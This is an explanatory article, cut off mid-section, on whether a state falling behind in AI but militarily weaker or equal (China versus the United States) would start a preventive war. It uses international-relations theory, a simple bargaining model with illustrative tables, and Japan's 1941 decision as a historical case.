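# Preventive War Against an AI Leader by a Militarily Weaker or Equal Rival

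## What is preventive war, and which two balances of power are at issue?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because fighting now looks better than facing a stronger rival later. In the usual picture, a state that is still strong sees a rival catching up and attacks while it can expect to win.

The AI competition between the United States and China may not fit that picture. The United States leads in AI, and some analysts expect the most advanced systems to bring military power that no rival could match. If Chinese leaders come to believe this, they will have a motive for preventive war. But China is militarily weaker than the United States today, or at best roughly its equal, so it may lack the strength to act on that motive. The political scientist Jack Levy observes in *Preventive War* that states rarely adopt the strategy against stronger adversaries whose advantage is growing,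 though he names Japan's 1941 attack on the United States as an important exception.

### Preventive war, preemptive war and preventive strikes

Levy treats preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses military force to forestall an adverse power shift, meaning an expected change in what each state could win by fighting. Leaders who reason this way worry less about the current dispute than about what decline will bring, such as growing demands from the rival or a war under worse conditions. Germany in 1914 is a standard example. According to Levy, its military leaders were confident they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose a war against Russia and France together.

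Even there, the political scientist James Fearon concludes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), fear of Russian growth made Berlin much more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself. Levy knows of no war for which the preventive motive was a sufficient cause, and he calls a war preventive when that motive was the primary cause. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI sector. By Levy's definition, damage to data centers would not by itself make that a preventive war over AI.

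A state starts a preemptive war because it believes an attack is imminent and wants the advantage of striking first. The usual example is Israel's air attack on Egypt in June 1967, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers with no sheriff to stop them. Each would rather that both live than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. This danger exists even if neither is getting stronger. A state starts a preventive war, by contrast, solely because its rival is getting stronger, and the threat may be years away.

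A preventive strike is a limited attack meant to stop or delay the source of a rival's growing power, without trying to win a war. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor is an example. According to Levy, the decision to strike depends on how the target is likely to respond, how much damage the strike will do, and how soon the target could rebuild. If rebuilding takes only a few years, the delay may not be worth the risk. A strike can also grow into a full war if the target retaliates.

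Writers on AI often fail to distinguish these terms. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a possible attack on American data centers and chip plants as "preemptive", and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, uses the term "pre-emptive war". Both describe prevention, because the fear is of power that a rival would hold later. Mueller's term, "preventive attack", is deliberately loose and covers cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as well as missile strikes.

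### The commitment problem

War destroys things of value, so two states that can foresee its likely result could both gain by dividing the stakes accordingly without fighting. A theory of war between rational states has to explain why they don't reach that bargain. One of Fearon's explanations is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength, so its rival may not believe its promises today.

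Suppose two states can agree on how to divide some territory this year, but both know that one of them will be much stronger next year. The stronger state can then demand more, and the other will give way because a war would go worse for it than a bad settlement. The declining state can foresee this, and no higher authority exists to enforce the old terms. The rising state may try to prevent an attack by offering generous terms now. But it cannot offer more than everything currently in dispute, and one good year may not make up for all the poor ones after it. Attacking is then rational for the declining state if its expected decline is large enough compared with the damage it would suffer in a war.

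Preventive war can happen even when neither side is mistaken or malicious. They may agree exactly about who is stronger and when that will change, and both may want to avoid the losses of fighting. In Fearon's analysis, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Russia before 1914 might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans to remove Austria's and Germany's reason to strike, but Fearon judges such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". A stronger Russia would have pushed harder in the region, and Austria would have had little choice but to put up with it.

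*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that a large, rapid shift in power can make a peaceful bargain impossible to sustain, and that this mechanism is behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks and wars over territory that confers military advantage. Levy notes that a fast shift also leaves the declining state less time to arm, find allies or come to terms. Still, decline often does not lead to war. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from building nuclear weapons.

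Fearon thinks the rising state can ease the problem by transferring or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which reduced the rivals' incentive to attack. The nearest equivalent in AI would be for the leading state to hand over advanced chips or models, or to slow its own progress. A promise to share the benefits later is much weaker, because the leading state keeps the sources of its power.

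### Why an AI leader's promise may not remove the fear

The AI leader is the state ahead in AI, and the AI laggard is the state behind it. In the main case, the leader is the United States and the laggard is China. How much the laggard has to fear depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though some definitions are stricter than others. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, require only that AI match or exceed human performance over a broad range of tasks, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set the standard at the most competent humans. Mueller's definition also requires that AGI be able to improve itself and create new applications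 without human help. Self-improvement is the reason enthusiasts expect explosive growth and transformed militaries soon after AGI arrives.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues think it may follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over designing better AI systems. They see the current use of AI coding agents in AI engineering as an early stage of this feedback loop.

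Superintelligence might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist the state that holds it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adopt a definition under which the state could also keep this position indefinitely. They stress that such an advantage may be impossible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation to an acceptable level. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a sudden leap in military power would be decisive, because if AI improved it gradually, other states could keep rough parity by running their own projects.

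The laggard can be afraid without being certain of any of this. Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* ties the strength of the preventive motive to the expected rate of military decline, the margin of future inferiority and the probability of a later war, among other things. In later work, Levy adds that a permanent shift is more dangerous than a temporary one. In the mid-1930s, Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, which contributed greatly to appeasement. A decisive strategic advantage would be about as fast, large and lasting a power shift as possible.

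A state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier agreement, and by definition nobody could punish it for doing so. That includes a promise by the AI leader to leave its rivals alone and share the wealth that AI creates, which the LessWrong post describes as a very attractive prospect compared with risking nuclear war.

Patell and Guest show why the usual ways of making a promise credible can fail. A public pledge is more credible when voters would punish a government for breaking it or other governments would stop cooperating. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. Other governments can punish the leading state only if it has future dealings with them, and a dominant state may have little need for those dealings. Financial penalties might also fail, because a sum that looks enormous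 today could seem trivial once AI had made the economy many times larger. An aggressive government could therefore make the same pledge as a restrained one, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its promise.

The laggard has reason to doubt even a sincere promise, because governments change their aims. The officials who made the promise may leave office before the time comes to keep it, and Patell and Guest note that those who remain may want more once dominance is within reach. Fearon's model leaves out this further reason for doubt, because it treats states' aims as fixed.

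All of this is most convincing if the laggard feels sure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will get it, and that the leader would use it to threaten the laggard's survival. Patell and Guest think that real governments may be much less sure. Partial reassurance might then be enough to keep the laggard from attacking. If the laggard expects to catch up eventually, the reassurance has to hold only until it does.

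### The AI balance and the current military balance

Formal models of preventive war usually treat power as a single quantity. Levy doubts this is adequate, because states have feared very different things. In the 1930s France worried most about the German army and Britain about the German air force, while Japan in 1941 worried about its shortage of resources and American economic strength. For AI, a single measure would hide the difference at issue, so it helps to distinguish two balances of power.

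The AI balance describes which state has more capable AI and greater means to advance it, and by how much. The current military balance describes what each state's forces could do in a war fought now, before advanced AI has changed them. The laggard's fear comes mostly from the AI balance, which it expects to shape future wars, but its military options today depend mostly on the current military balance.

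The two balances can diverge for years because AI capability takes time to become weapons, forces and economic output. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon imagines that AGI produces a brilliant design for a drone swarm. Building the factories and organizing production would still take a thousand small decisions, and the armed forces would then face thousands more before they could use the swarm in battle. People and organizations disagree about many of these decisions, and better ideas do not end the disagreements. Mueller assumes that AGI would take more than a few years after its arrival to spread widely through major economies and militaries. The delay would presumably be shorter for cyberattacks, which need no production line.

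Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise separates the race to develop AGI from the race to put AI to military use, and argues that the benefits of winning will almost certainly not be immediate. A country could lose the race to AGI and still do better over time if it adopted AI widely and managed accidents well. So a lead in the AI balance does not guarantee a matching lead in military power later, although a frightened laggard may assume it does.

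The military balance is also easier for a rival to observe than the balance in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count the way one counts planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Satellite images can give an idea of a data center's computing capacity, as the LessWrong post notes, but they do not show which algorithms run inside it.

In the classic theory, the declining state is also the stronger one. The lower two rows of the table show the mismatch, where the state falling behind in AI is militarily weaker than its rival or equal to it today.

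| The AI laggard's military position today | What it fears | What it could do now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger (the classic case) | Losing an advantage that it still holds | Start a war with a good chance of winning, or strike and rely on its superior forces to discourage a reply |
| Roughly equal (mismatch) | Falling from parity into dependence on the leader's goodwill | Start a costly war with no clear favorite, or strike and expect a reply of similar weight |
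| Weaker (mismatch) | Seeing a limited inferiority become complete and permanent | Start a war that it would probably lose, or try a limited strike or sabotage and risk a reply from stronger forces |

In the top row, the expected power shift and the state of the armed forces both favor acting early. In the bottom row, the expected shift favors acting early, but the state of the armed forces weighs against it. Levy expects the preventive motive to be stronger when the coming shift is larger, when victory now is more likely, and when winning would involve fewer losses. A weaker laggard may face an enormous shift and poor odds at the same time. Bismarck's remark that preventive war "is like suicide for fear of death" fits such a laggard better than it fits a strong state in decline.

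A limited strike does not require the attacker to defeat the leader's armed forces. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a laggard might expect such an attack to stay limited, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Their reasoning depends on the laggard believing it could destroy enough of the leader's AI infrastructure to remove the lead.

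## Must the attacking state be the stronger one?

A weaker or equal state can have a motive for preventive war. Levy wrote in 1987 that any state in decline relative to a particular adversary may take preventive action. A state whose capabilities are growing may still want to strike if its adversary's are growing faster. China could be in that position if its armed forces and AI industry both kept improving while the United States pulled further ahead.

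Having a motive is different from acting on it, though, and Levy thinks that weaker states rarely do.

### Why theorists expect a stronger attacker

Levy's main explanation is that leaders of weaker states seldom expect to win a war now with acceptable losses. But Levy adds that a state strong enough to be almost certain of winning faces no immediate threat from its rival, so it has less reason to hurry. The motive for preventive war should therefore be strongest in a state that expects to win now but sees its advantage shrinking.

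A leading state may also have more to lose. Levy argues that its incentives for prevention are particularly strong because it has disproportionate influence over how the international system distributes benefits. A second-ranked state has less of that influence to protect. This argument is weaker if the AI leader is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because the second-ranked state could then lose its independence as well as its rank.

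Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that the state most likely to start a major war is the dominant military power once it has begun to decline, and that the danger grows if its leaders expect the decline to be deep and inevitable. The theory assumes that states want security and can't be sure of one another's future intentions. Copeland counts economic and potential power separately from military power, because a state can have the best army in the world while falling behind in the resources that will support armies later.

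Copeland argues that how strong the attacker must be depends on the number of great powers. In a multipolar system, which has several, a declining state is likely to start a major war only if it has significant military superiority. Levy, drawing on Copeland, says this is partly because a preventive war weakens the attacker as well as its rival, and a third power can then take advantage. In a bipolar system, which has two great powers, no third state is strong enough to do so. Copeland therefore thinks the declining state can attack when it is only roughly equal, and "sometimes even if it is second-ranked".

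That nearly describes the mismatch, but it has less evidence behind it than the rest of the theory. Copeland cites three bipolar rivalries in which the two great powers were essentially equal when war began: Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs. These cases support the claim about equals, but none shows a clearly inferior state choosing to attack, and "sometimes" does not specify how inferior the attacker could be. Copeland also expects the dominant state to be the most likely attacker in any system, including a bipolar one. Under the theory, an attack by a second-ranked China is therefore possible but not likely.

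Levy gives another reason to worry about bipolar systems. A declining state in one has no potential ally of comparable weight, whereas in a multipolar system it can hope to find allies who will help it deter its rival later. China's position today is similar in that no potential ally could make up for a large American lead in AI. The United States has substantial allies, so China's odds are worse than a comparison of the two countries alone would suggest.

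### Could a rising challenger attack first?

In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler expect the rising state to attack, rather than the dominant one. They reject the old balance-of-power view that equality keeps the peace and the stronger party is the likely aggressor. In their theory of power transitions, a dominant state keeps the system stable because the existing order suits it. War becomes likely when a second-ranked state approaches equality, and that state attacks to win the status and rewards the existing order denied it. The attacker may well be the weaker side, but its war isn't preventive, because its power relative to the dominant state is growing.

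Copeland objects that a rising state should wait, because it can get what it wants more easily once it is stronger, whether that is security, status or anything else. He adds that German leaders in both world wars did not go to war until they saw that Germany was declining, and that in seven major wars before 1900 the declining power brought on the fighting.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure Germany's strength. By one set of estimates that Copeland cites, Germany in 1914 was almost as powerful as Britain, Russia and France combined, which would put it well past parity with any one of them. Organski and Kugler found that the world wars came after Germany had overtaken Britain but before Germany's coalition had overtaken Britain's. Germany was therefore the stronger attacker when compared with Britain alone, but the weaker one when coalitions are compared. The same choice affects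 whether one judges China to be weaker than the United States or roughly equal to it.

It can be just as hard to say whether a state is rising or declining. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs (2018) describe Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states. They point out that the models of Fearon and Powell do not predict war by such states, which have an interest in keeping the peace while they grow. Copeland and Levy see Japan in 1941 as a state that expected to decline. Much of this disagreement is about whether to judge a state's direction by its past growth or by what its leaders expected next.

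For decades China has looked like the rising challenger in Organski and Kugler's theory. If its leaders came to believe that AI would reverse that rise, China would look more like Copeland's Germany, a state that had grown strong and now expected to decline. But it would still lack the military superiority that Copeland attributes to Germany.

### What the statistics show about unequal rivals

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, tests whether an unequal balance of power makes preventive conflict more likely, using rivalries in which one state's pursuit of nuclear weapons led to an expected power shift. Schub finds that the risk is greatest when a dominant power faces a rival that is conventionally weak but rising. Schub also finds that transitions in which the rising state approaches and passes parity are not particularly risky, although scholars have long considered them especially dangerous.

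Schub's poster on the same project, also titled *Unfair Fights*, estimates the size of the effect. It covers 113 observations of rivals with nuclear programs and 16 of shifts in capability among major powers, and measures relative strength by military spending. Moving from near parity (Egypt and Iraq) to a very unequal balance (the United States and Iraq) raises the estimated probability of preventive conflict by 21 percentage points, from a baseline of 16%.

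Schub argues that a stronger state can expect smaller losses and a more predictable outcome from war, as it would if it fought Nauru rather than China. Predictability matters to leaders who dislike risk. Because war looks better to the stronger state, a smaller power shift is enough to make it attack. Near parity, it takes a larger shift, which Schub considered good news for the United States and China.

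These results count against an attack by a weaker laggard, but none of them concerns AI. The optimistic remark on the United States and China seems to be based on the familiar transition, in which China gradually catches up. If AI gave the United States a sudden advantage, China would be the declining state, and the shift might be as large as the argument requires. Schub also warns that expected power shifts do not occur at random. If the initial balance of power affects which states try for nuclear weapons, its effect on war is harder to isolate.

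Schub's two mechanisms work against each other when the declining state is already the weaker one. It would suffer heavy losses in a war, which discourages an attack. But its defeat would be fairly predictable, so aversion to uncertainty restrains it less than it would at even odds. The losses probably matter more, and a simple model shows how much the decision to attack depends on them.

### How much strength does an attacker need?

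The model follows Fearon and Powell (2006), with the cost of war expressed as a share of everything at stake. Two states divide something worth 1, such as territory, influence or the gains from trade, in every period (for example, a year) indefinitely.

Both states care somewhat less about the future than about the present. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. If each period is a year and δ is 0.95, receiving 1 next year is worth 0.95 now. If what is at stake is worth 1 every year, starting now, its total value today is 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1−δ), or 20 when δ is 0.95.

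Let p be the declining state's chance of winning an all-out war now. The winner takes everything from then on and the loser gets nothing. Whoever wins, the war costs the declining state a share k of everything at stake. If k is 0.2 and δ is 0.95, the war costs it as much as four years of the whole prize. What the declining state can expect from attacking now is therefore

(p − k) / (1 − δ).

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most the rising state can offer it today is the whole of today's value, which is 1. Promises of generous shares later are not credible because of the commitment problem. Suppose the shift in power is so large that the declining state will be too weak to gain anything by fighting later. The rising state can then take everything from the second year onward, so peace is worth at most 1 to the declining state.

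The declining state attacks if war is worth more than that, so (p − k)/(1 − δ) > 1. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and moving k across gives

p > k + (1 − δ).

The chance of winning must exceed the cost of war by more than 1 − δ, which is today's share of the total value. With δ at 0.95, that share is 0.05, so the chance of winning must be above 0.25 when war costs 0.2 of everything at stake, and above 0.65 when it costs 0.6.

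| Chance of winning now (p) | Value of war if k = 0.2 | Attack? | Value of war if k = 0.6 | Attack? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 8 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 6 | Yes | −2 | No |
| 0.3 | 2 | Yes | −6 | No |
| 0.2 | 0 | No | −8 | No |

In every row, peace is worth at most 1. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for China or the United States.

The state with a 30% chance of winning still attacks when the losses from fighting are fairly small, because a 30% chance of getting everything is better than one good year followed by nothing. At the higher level of losses, even the state that would probably win stays at peace.

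The threshold implies that the attacker need not be the stronger side if the cost of war, k, is low enough. With δ at 0.95, a state with less than even odds of winning may attack when k is below 0.45, but above that only a state with better than even odds will. When k exceeds 0.95, even a state certain to win would prefer peace, which is why the prospect of nuclear retaliation matters so much.

The threshold also depends on patience. If δ is 0.8, today's value makes up a fifth of everything at stake, and the threshold at k = 0.2 rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The state with a chance of 0.3 would then accept the one good year instead of attacking. Leaders who think mostly about the near future are easier to satisfy with immediate concessions. Levy suggests that elections shorten horizons, because democratic leaders can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors.

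The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. It cannot credibly threaten to fight next year if the rising state demands too much, because by then it will be weaker and giving way will be better for it than fighting. Fearon notes that such a threat, if the rising state believed it, would make preventive war unnecessary.

### What if the decline is only partial?

A declining state may keep enough strength that fighting later would still be worth something. Let p′ be its chance of winning after the shift, and suppose that p′ is greater than k. The rising state must then leave it a share of p′ − k in every later year, because otherwise it would fight. Peace is worth at most 1 today plus the discounted value of those shares, or 1 + δ(p′ − k)/(1 − δ). Comparing this with the value of war now, and simplifying, gives the condition for an attack:

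p − δp′ > (1 − δ)(1 + k).

If δ is 0.95 and k is 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.06. A state whose chance of winning is 0.6 attacks if that chance would fall to 0.5, because 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.125, but not if it would fall only to 0.58, because 0.6 − 0.95 × 0.58 = 0.049.

This is Fearon's condition in different notation. Fearon uses p₁ and p₂ for the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and treats the cost of war as a fixed amount C. The declining state then attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)². The two conditions match when k = C(1 − δ). Schub observes that in this form the initial balance of power does not affect the size of the shift that causes war, if one measures the shift as δp₂ − p₁. A weak state would then seem as ready to attack as a strong one.

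But the condition holds only if the declining state would still have something to gain by fighting after the shift. If a state's chance of winning falls from 0.2 to zero and k is 0.2, the formula implies that it should attack, since 0.2 is greater than 0.06, yet the table above shows that this war is worth nothing to it. When p′ is below k, the simpler threshold from the full-decline case applies instead, and initial weakness begins to matter.

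The next table shows this for the same four states, again with δ at 0.95 and k at 0.2. The middle column gives how far a state must expect its chance of winning to fall before it attacks. The last column gives the largest fall that can hurt its bargaining position. Once a state's chance of winning is down to k, it would not fight anyway, so a further fall does not weaken its bargaining position any more.

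| Chance of winning now | Fall needed to cause an attack | Largest fall that can hurt it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | More than 3.2 points | 40 points |
| 50% | More than 3.7 points | 30 points |
| 30% | More than 4.7 points | 10 points |
| 20% | More than 5.3 points | 0 points |

A weak state has less useful strength to lose. The state at 60% can lose 40 points of it and will attack over the loss of four. The state at 20% has none left to lose, because the rising state can already ignore its threats. It may be unhappy about the coming shift, but war would not improve its situation.

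The weak state also needs a slightly larger fall in power before it attacks, because the rising state can compensate it more easily. If the rising state offers the whole prize for a year, a state that could expect only a tenth of it by fighting gains more from the offer than a state that could expect four tenths.

The falls in the table give a state enough reason to attack only if they happen within one period. If the state at 60% lost two points a year for twenty years, it would end up at 20% without ever having enough reason to attack, because the rising state could compensate it for each year's loss. Powell derives the more general result that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. An abrupt breakthrough in AI would therefore be much more dangerous than steady American progress to the same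 point.

Powell's own example of preventive war is less favorable to weak attackers. War destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the declining state makes the offers. Because the rising state would also lose by fighting, the declining state can keep a share d of the prize even if it is completely disarmed. If both sides are very patient, the declining state attacks only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth of the prize. If war destroys half or more, no shift in power leads to an attack.

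The two versions differ on how weak an attacker can be because they make different assumptions about how much of the gain from peace the rising state can keep. The first is probably closer to what a laggard fears from a decisive strategic advantage, since a state that no rival could resist would not need to share anything. In both versions, a state can rationally attack with a less than even chance of winning, but weakness and a costly war can together rule out an attack, however much the state fears the future.

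### How far can the model be trusted?

The tables assign every state the same cost of war, which makes weak states look more willing to attack than they would be. By Schub's reasoning, the cost is higher against a stronger opponent, so a military disadvantage both lowers a state's chance of winning and raises its cost of war. If the state with a 30% chance of winning faced a cost of 0.3 instead of 0.2, its threshold would be 0.35 and it would stay at peace.

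Higher stakes, by contrast, lower k, because k is the damage from war as a share of everything at stake. Suppose k is 0.6 in an ordinary rivalry, so that none of the four states attacks. If AI doubled the stakes while the damage stayed the same, k would fall to 0.3 and the threshold to 0.35. The states with chances of 0.6 and 0.5 would now attack. Chinese leaders who thought that their country's survival depended on the AI race would therefore have a lower k than leaders who saw a contest over markets and prestige, even if both groups expected the same war.

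The model also assumes that peace costs nothing. Powell points out that deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may attack to end that expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A laggard trying to match the leader's spending on AI and arms could feel similar pressure. But it would save that money only if it won, so this motive is also weaker in a state that is unlikely to win.

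#### One decision-maker

Fearon's model gives each country a single decision-maker, who gains or loses as the country does. Real leaders may care more about staying in office. Powell models this by having a ruling faction and its domestic opponents share whatever the country has, with the larger part going to the faction in power. If victory would improve the rulers' chances of keeping power, they may prefer war to every settlement the other country would accept.

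As a hypothetical example of how this affects a weaker state, suppose that the faction in power gets 90% of the country's share, and that the rulers have a 50% chance of staying in power under a peaceful settlement and a 90% chance after a victory. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, they choose war when the country's chance of winning is above 39%, but if it destroys three fifths, they choose peace whatever the country's chance of winning.

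If rulers are in such trouble at home that settling would leave them only a 10% chance of staying in power, the required chance of winning drops to about 7% in the less destructive war and 42% in the more destructive one. Powell's formula assumes that defeat leaves both factions with nothing. But rulers who expect to lose power anyway risk little by fighting, so a war can be worth it for them even when it isn't for their country. This would apply to China only if its leaders thought that falling behind in AI threatened their hold on power and that a war could save it, which is much more specific than a general fear of American strength.

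The type of government may matter too. Randall Schweller, in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992), argues that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war and that no democracy has ever started one. Levy thinks the claim about democracies is too strong but finds it plausible that they face more constraints. He also cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. An authoritarian laggard would therefore be somewhat less deterred from attacking when its odds are poor.

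#### Known odds

In the model, both states know each other's chances of winning, but in practice their estimates can differ widely. Fearon writes that just before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Those estimates add up to well over 100%, so at least one side was wrong.

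Misjudging the chance of winning matters most for a state near the threshold. With k at 0.2, a state whose true chance is 0.2 should stay at peace, but it will attack if its generals persuade its leaders that the chance is 0.3. The opposite mistake would keep a state above the threshold from attacking. A stronger state has more margin for error, since at 0.6 it could underestimate its chance by 30 percentage points and still attack. Forecasts of a weaker state's behavior are therefore less reliable, because they depend more on what its leaders believe.

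A surprise attack could give a weaker state a considerably better chance of winning than a comparison of forces suggests. Fearon separates a state's chance of winning if it attacks first from its chance if both sides mobilize and attack together, and the former is the one that matters to a preventive attacker. A state with a 20% chance in a war that both sides had prepared for might have a 30% chance if it struck without warning, which would put it above the threshold for the less damaging war.

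The model's states are also risk-neutral, so they value a 30% chance of everything as much as a certain 30% share. Levy reports evidence that people take more risks when facing losses, and that political leaders tend to run excessive risks to keep what they have. People also discount future losses less than future gains, so the bad years after a power shift weigh more heavily. Both tendencies would lead a declining state to accept worse odds than the tables allow, and Levy considers Japan's decision in 1941 a good example. Doubt about whether the power shift will happen has the opposite effect, because it gives the laggard a reason to wait.

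#### Total war only

Every war in the model ends with one side taking everything permanently. Following the historian Geoffrey Blainey, Bahar Leventoğlu and Branislav Slantchev (2007) argue that an explanation of why wars start should also account for how they end, and they criticize this whole family of models for failing to do so. Unless one state destroys the other, it isn't clear how fighting removes the commitment problem. The loser might rebuild, and the two states would then face the same shift in power again.

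This is a serious difficulty for a weaker attacker. Because China could not conquer the United States, p would have to mean the chance that a war ended the American lead in AI and gave some assurance that it would not return. A negotiated peace after a Chinese victory in the western Pacific might leave American laboratories and chip supplies intact. China would then have suffered the losses of a war and still face the future it had fought to avoid.

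The model also leaves out reputation. Fearon notes that small states and groups sometimes fight losing wars against much larger ones, as Finland did against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia, to develop a reputation for being hard to subjugate. A state might accept poor odds for that reason when an opponent is already trying to subdue it. The argument applies poorly to a laggard deciding whether to start a war, since an AI leader with a decisive advantage would have little reason to care how hard its rival had once fought.

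The model does not cover a limited strike, because its chance of success could be much higher than the attacker's chance of winning a war.

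## Have weaker states started preventive wars?

Japan twice attacked a country with much greater resources because its leaders expected their own position to get worse. Its attack on Russia in 1904 led to a favorable peace, and its attack on the United States in 1941 led to complete defeat. Both attacks became full wars, but an AI laggard might only want to strike the source of its rival's lead. The closest precedents for such a limited strike are attacks on nuclear programs, and weaker states have made very few of them.

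### Japan and the United States, 1941

In July 1941, four years into its war in China, Japan occupied southern Indochina, which put its troops within reach of the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The United States froze Japanese assets and on August 1 effectively banned oil exports to Japan, according to *Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024). Japan imported about 90% of its oil and bought most of that from the United States, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009). President Roosevelt had meant to let some oil through, because he thought a complete embargo would drive Japan to seize the Indies. But the officials who controlled the licenses turned down every Japanese request, and Roosevelt did not overrule them.

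Japan's leaders now had a deadline, because by Record's estimate their oil stocks would last 18 to 24 months at normal consumption, and less if they began major operations. Hideki Tojo, the general who became prime minister in October, warned colleagues that in two years the armed forces would have no oil and the ships would stop moving. The previous prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, asked why Japan could not live with broken economic relations and stay out of war. According to the historian Louis Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, Tojo answered that this would mean "gradual impoverishment".

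The naval balance was moving against Japan too. In late 1941 its navy had 70% of the tonnage of the American navy, including the ships in the Atlantic. Japanese planners expected that figure to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944, based on the two countries' building programs. The balance of air power was shifting even faster. Japan built more than twice as many combat aircraft as the United States in 1941, but in 1944 the United States built more than four times as many as Japan.

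Japan was weaker than the United States overall, but for the moment it was the stronger power in the Pacific. It had ten aircraft carriers there against three American ones, and it also had more battleships, cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Morton writes that the Japanese army and navy expected American reinforcements to make their plan extremely hazardous, if not impossible, by March 1942.

#### What the planners knew

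Historians commonly put America's industrial advantage over Japan at about ten to one. *Planning for War* (2020), an essay on the Japanese army's elite staff officers, puts Japan's manufacturing output in the late 1930s at one-ninth of America's and maintains that the army's planners knew this. Two graduates of the army's staff college, Jiro Akimaru and Hideo Iwakuro, led groups that compared Japan's economy with those of its likely enemies. Record, however, argues that the army never seriously assessed the United States as an enemy and left that war to the navy. Both accounts can be true if the officers who pressed for war ignored these groups' work.

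The navy's leaders were more realistic about Japan's chances. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, told Konoye in 1940 that he could "run wild for half a year, maybe a year" but had no confidence in the outcome after that. About two months before the attack, Yamamoto still argued that Japan must not start a war with so little chance of success.

Others thought peace would be worse. In a paper for an imperial conference in September 1941, the war and navy ministries argued that concessions would buy only temporary peace. They expected the United States to demand more once it had strengthened its military position, until Japan had submitted completely. The ministries were describing the commitment problem from the declining state's side. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the same conference that Japan faced ruin whether it fought or submitted,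 and so had to fight.

In Fearon's and Powell's model, a leader who believes, as Nagano did, that ruin is coming anyway has little to lose by fighting, so almost any chance of winning is enough reason to go to war. Nagano's belief was badly mistaken, because giving up an empire in China would have harmed Japan far less than the war did. But the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Record quotes, found a "prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives" in the records of these meetings, and considers the decision rational by the usual standard.

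Washington did little to make peace more attractive to Japan. In November American officials drafted a temporary agreement to postpone the crisis. The army and navy wanted it for the time it would give them to reinforce the Philippines, but Roosevelt dropped it, partly because China and Britain objected. The agreement might not have worked for long anyway, because each month the American commanders gained would have left Japan less time to attack on favorable terms.

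#### The hope for a limited war

Japan planned to disable the Pacific Fleet, seize Southeast Asia and fortify a ring of islands around it, but not to invade the United States. Morton writes that the planners expected this to keep the Americans from taking the offensive for 18 months to two years. By then Japan would have the region's oil, rubber and bauxite, and the Americans would have to fight their way from island to island.

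The planners admitted that they could not make the United States surrender. They hoped instead that it would settle, perhaps after Britain fell to Germany or American opinion turned against the war. Many of them also thought Americans were too comfortable and too divided to endure a long war.

Japan's opening offensive went much as planned, and it conquered Southeast Asia. But the attack on Pearl Harbor put only two of the eight battleships there permanently out of action and missed the fleet's three carriers, which were away. It also ended the American argument about whether to fight. The United States built 8,812 naval vessels during the war, and Japan built 589. Japan held out for more than three and a half years. Okazaki and Okubo show that it did so partly by finding substitutes for the raw materials that American submarines cut off.

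Morton suggests that Japan's biggest mistake may have been to attack the United States at all. Japan's objectives were in Southeast Asia, and if it had attacked only British and Dutch territory, Roosevelt would have had to ask a reluctant Congress to declare war. In a February 1941 poll, only 39% of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore. Japan's naval leaders assumed that the United States would fight for Britain regardless, so they struck first, which ended Congress's reluctance.

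#### How preventive was it?

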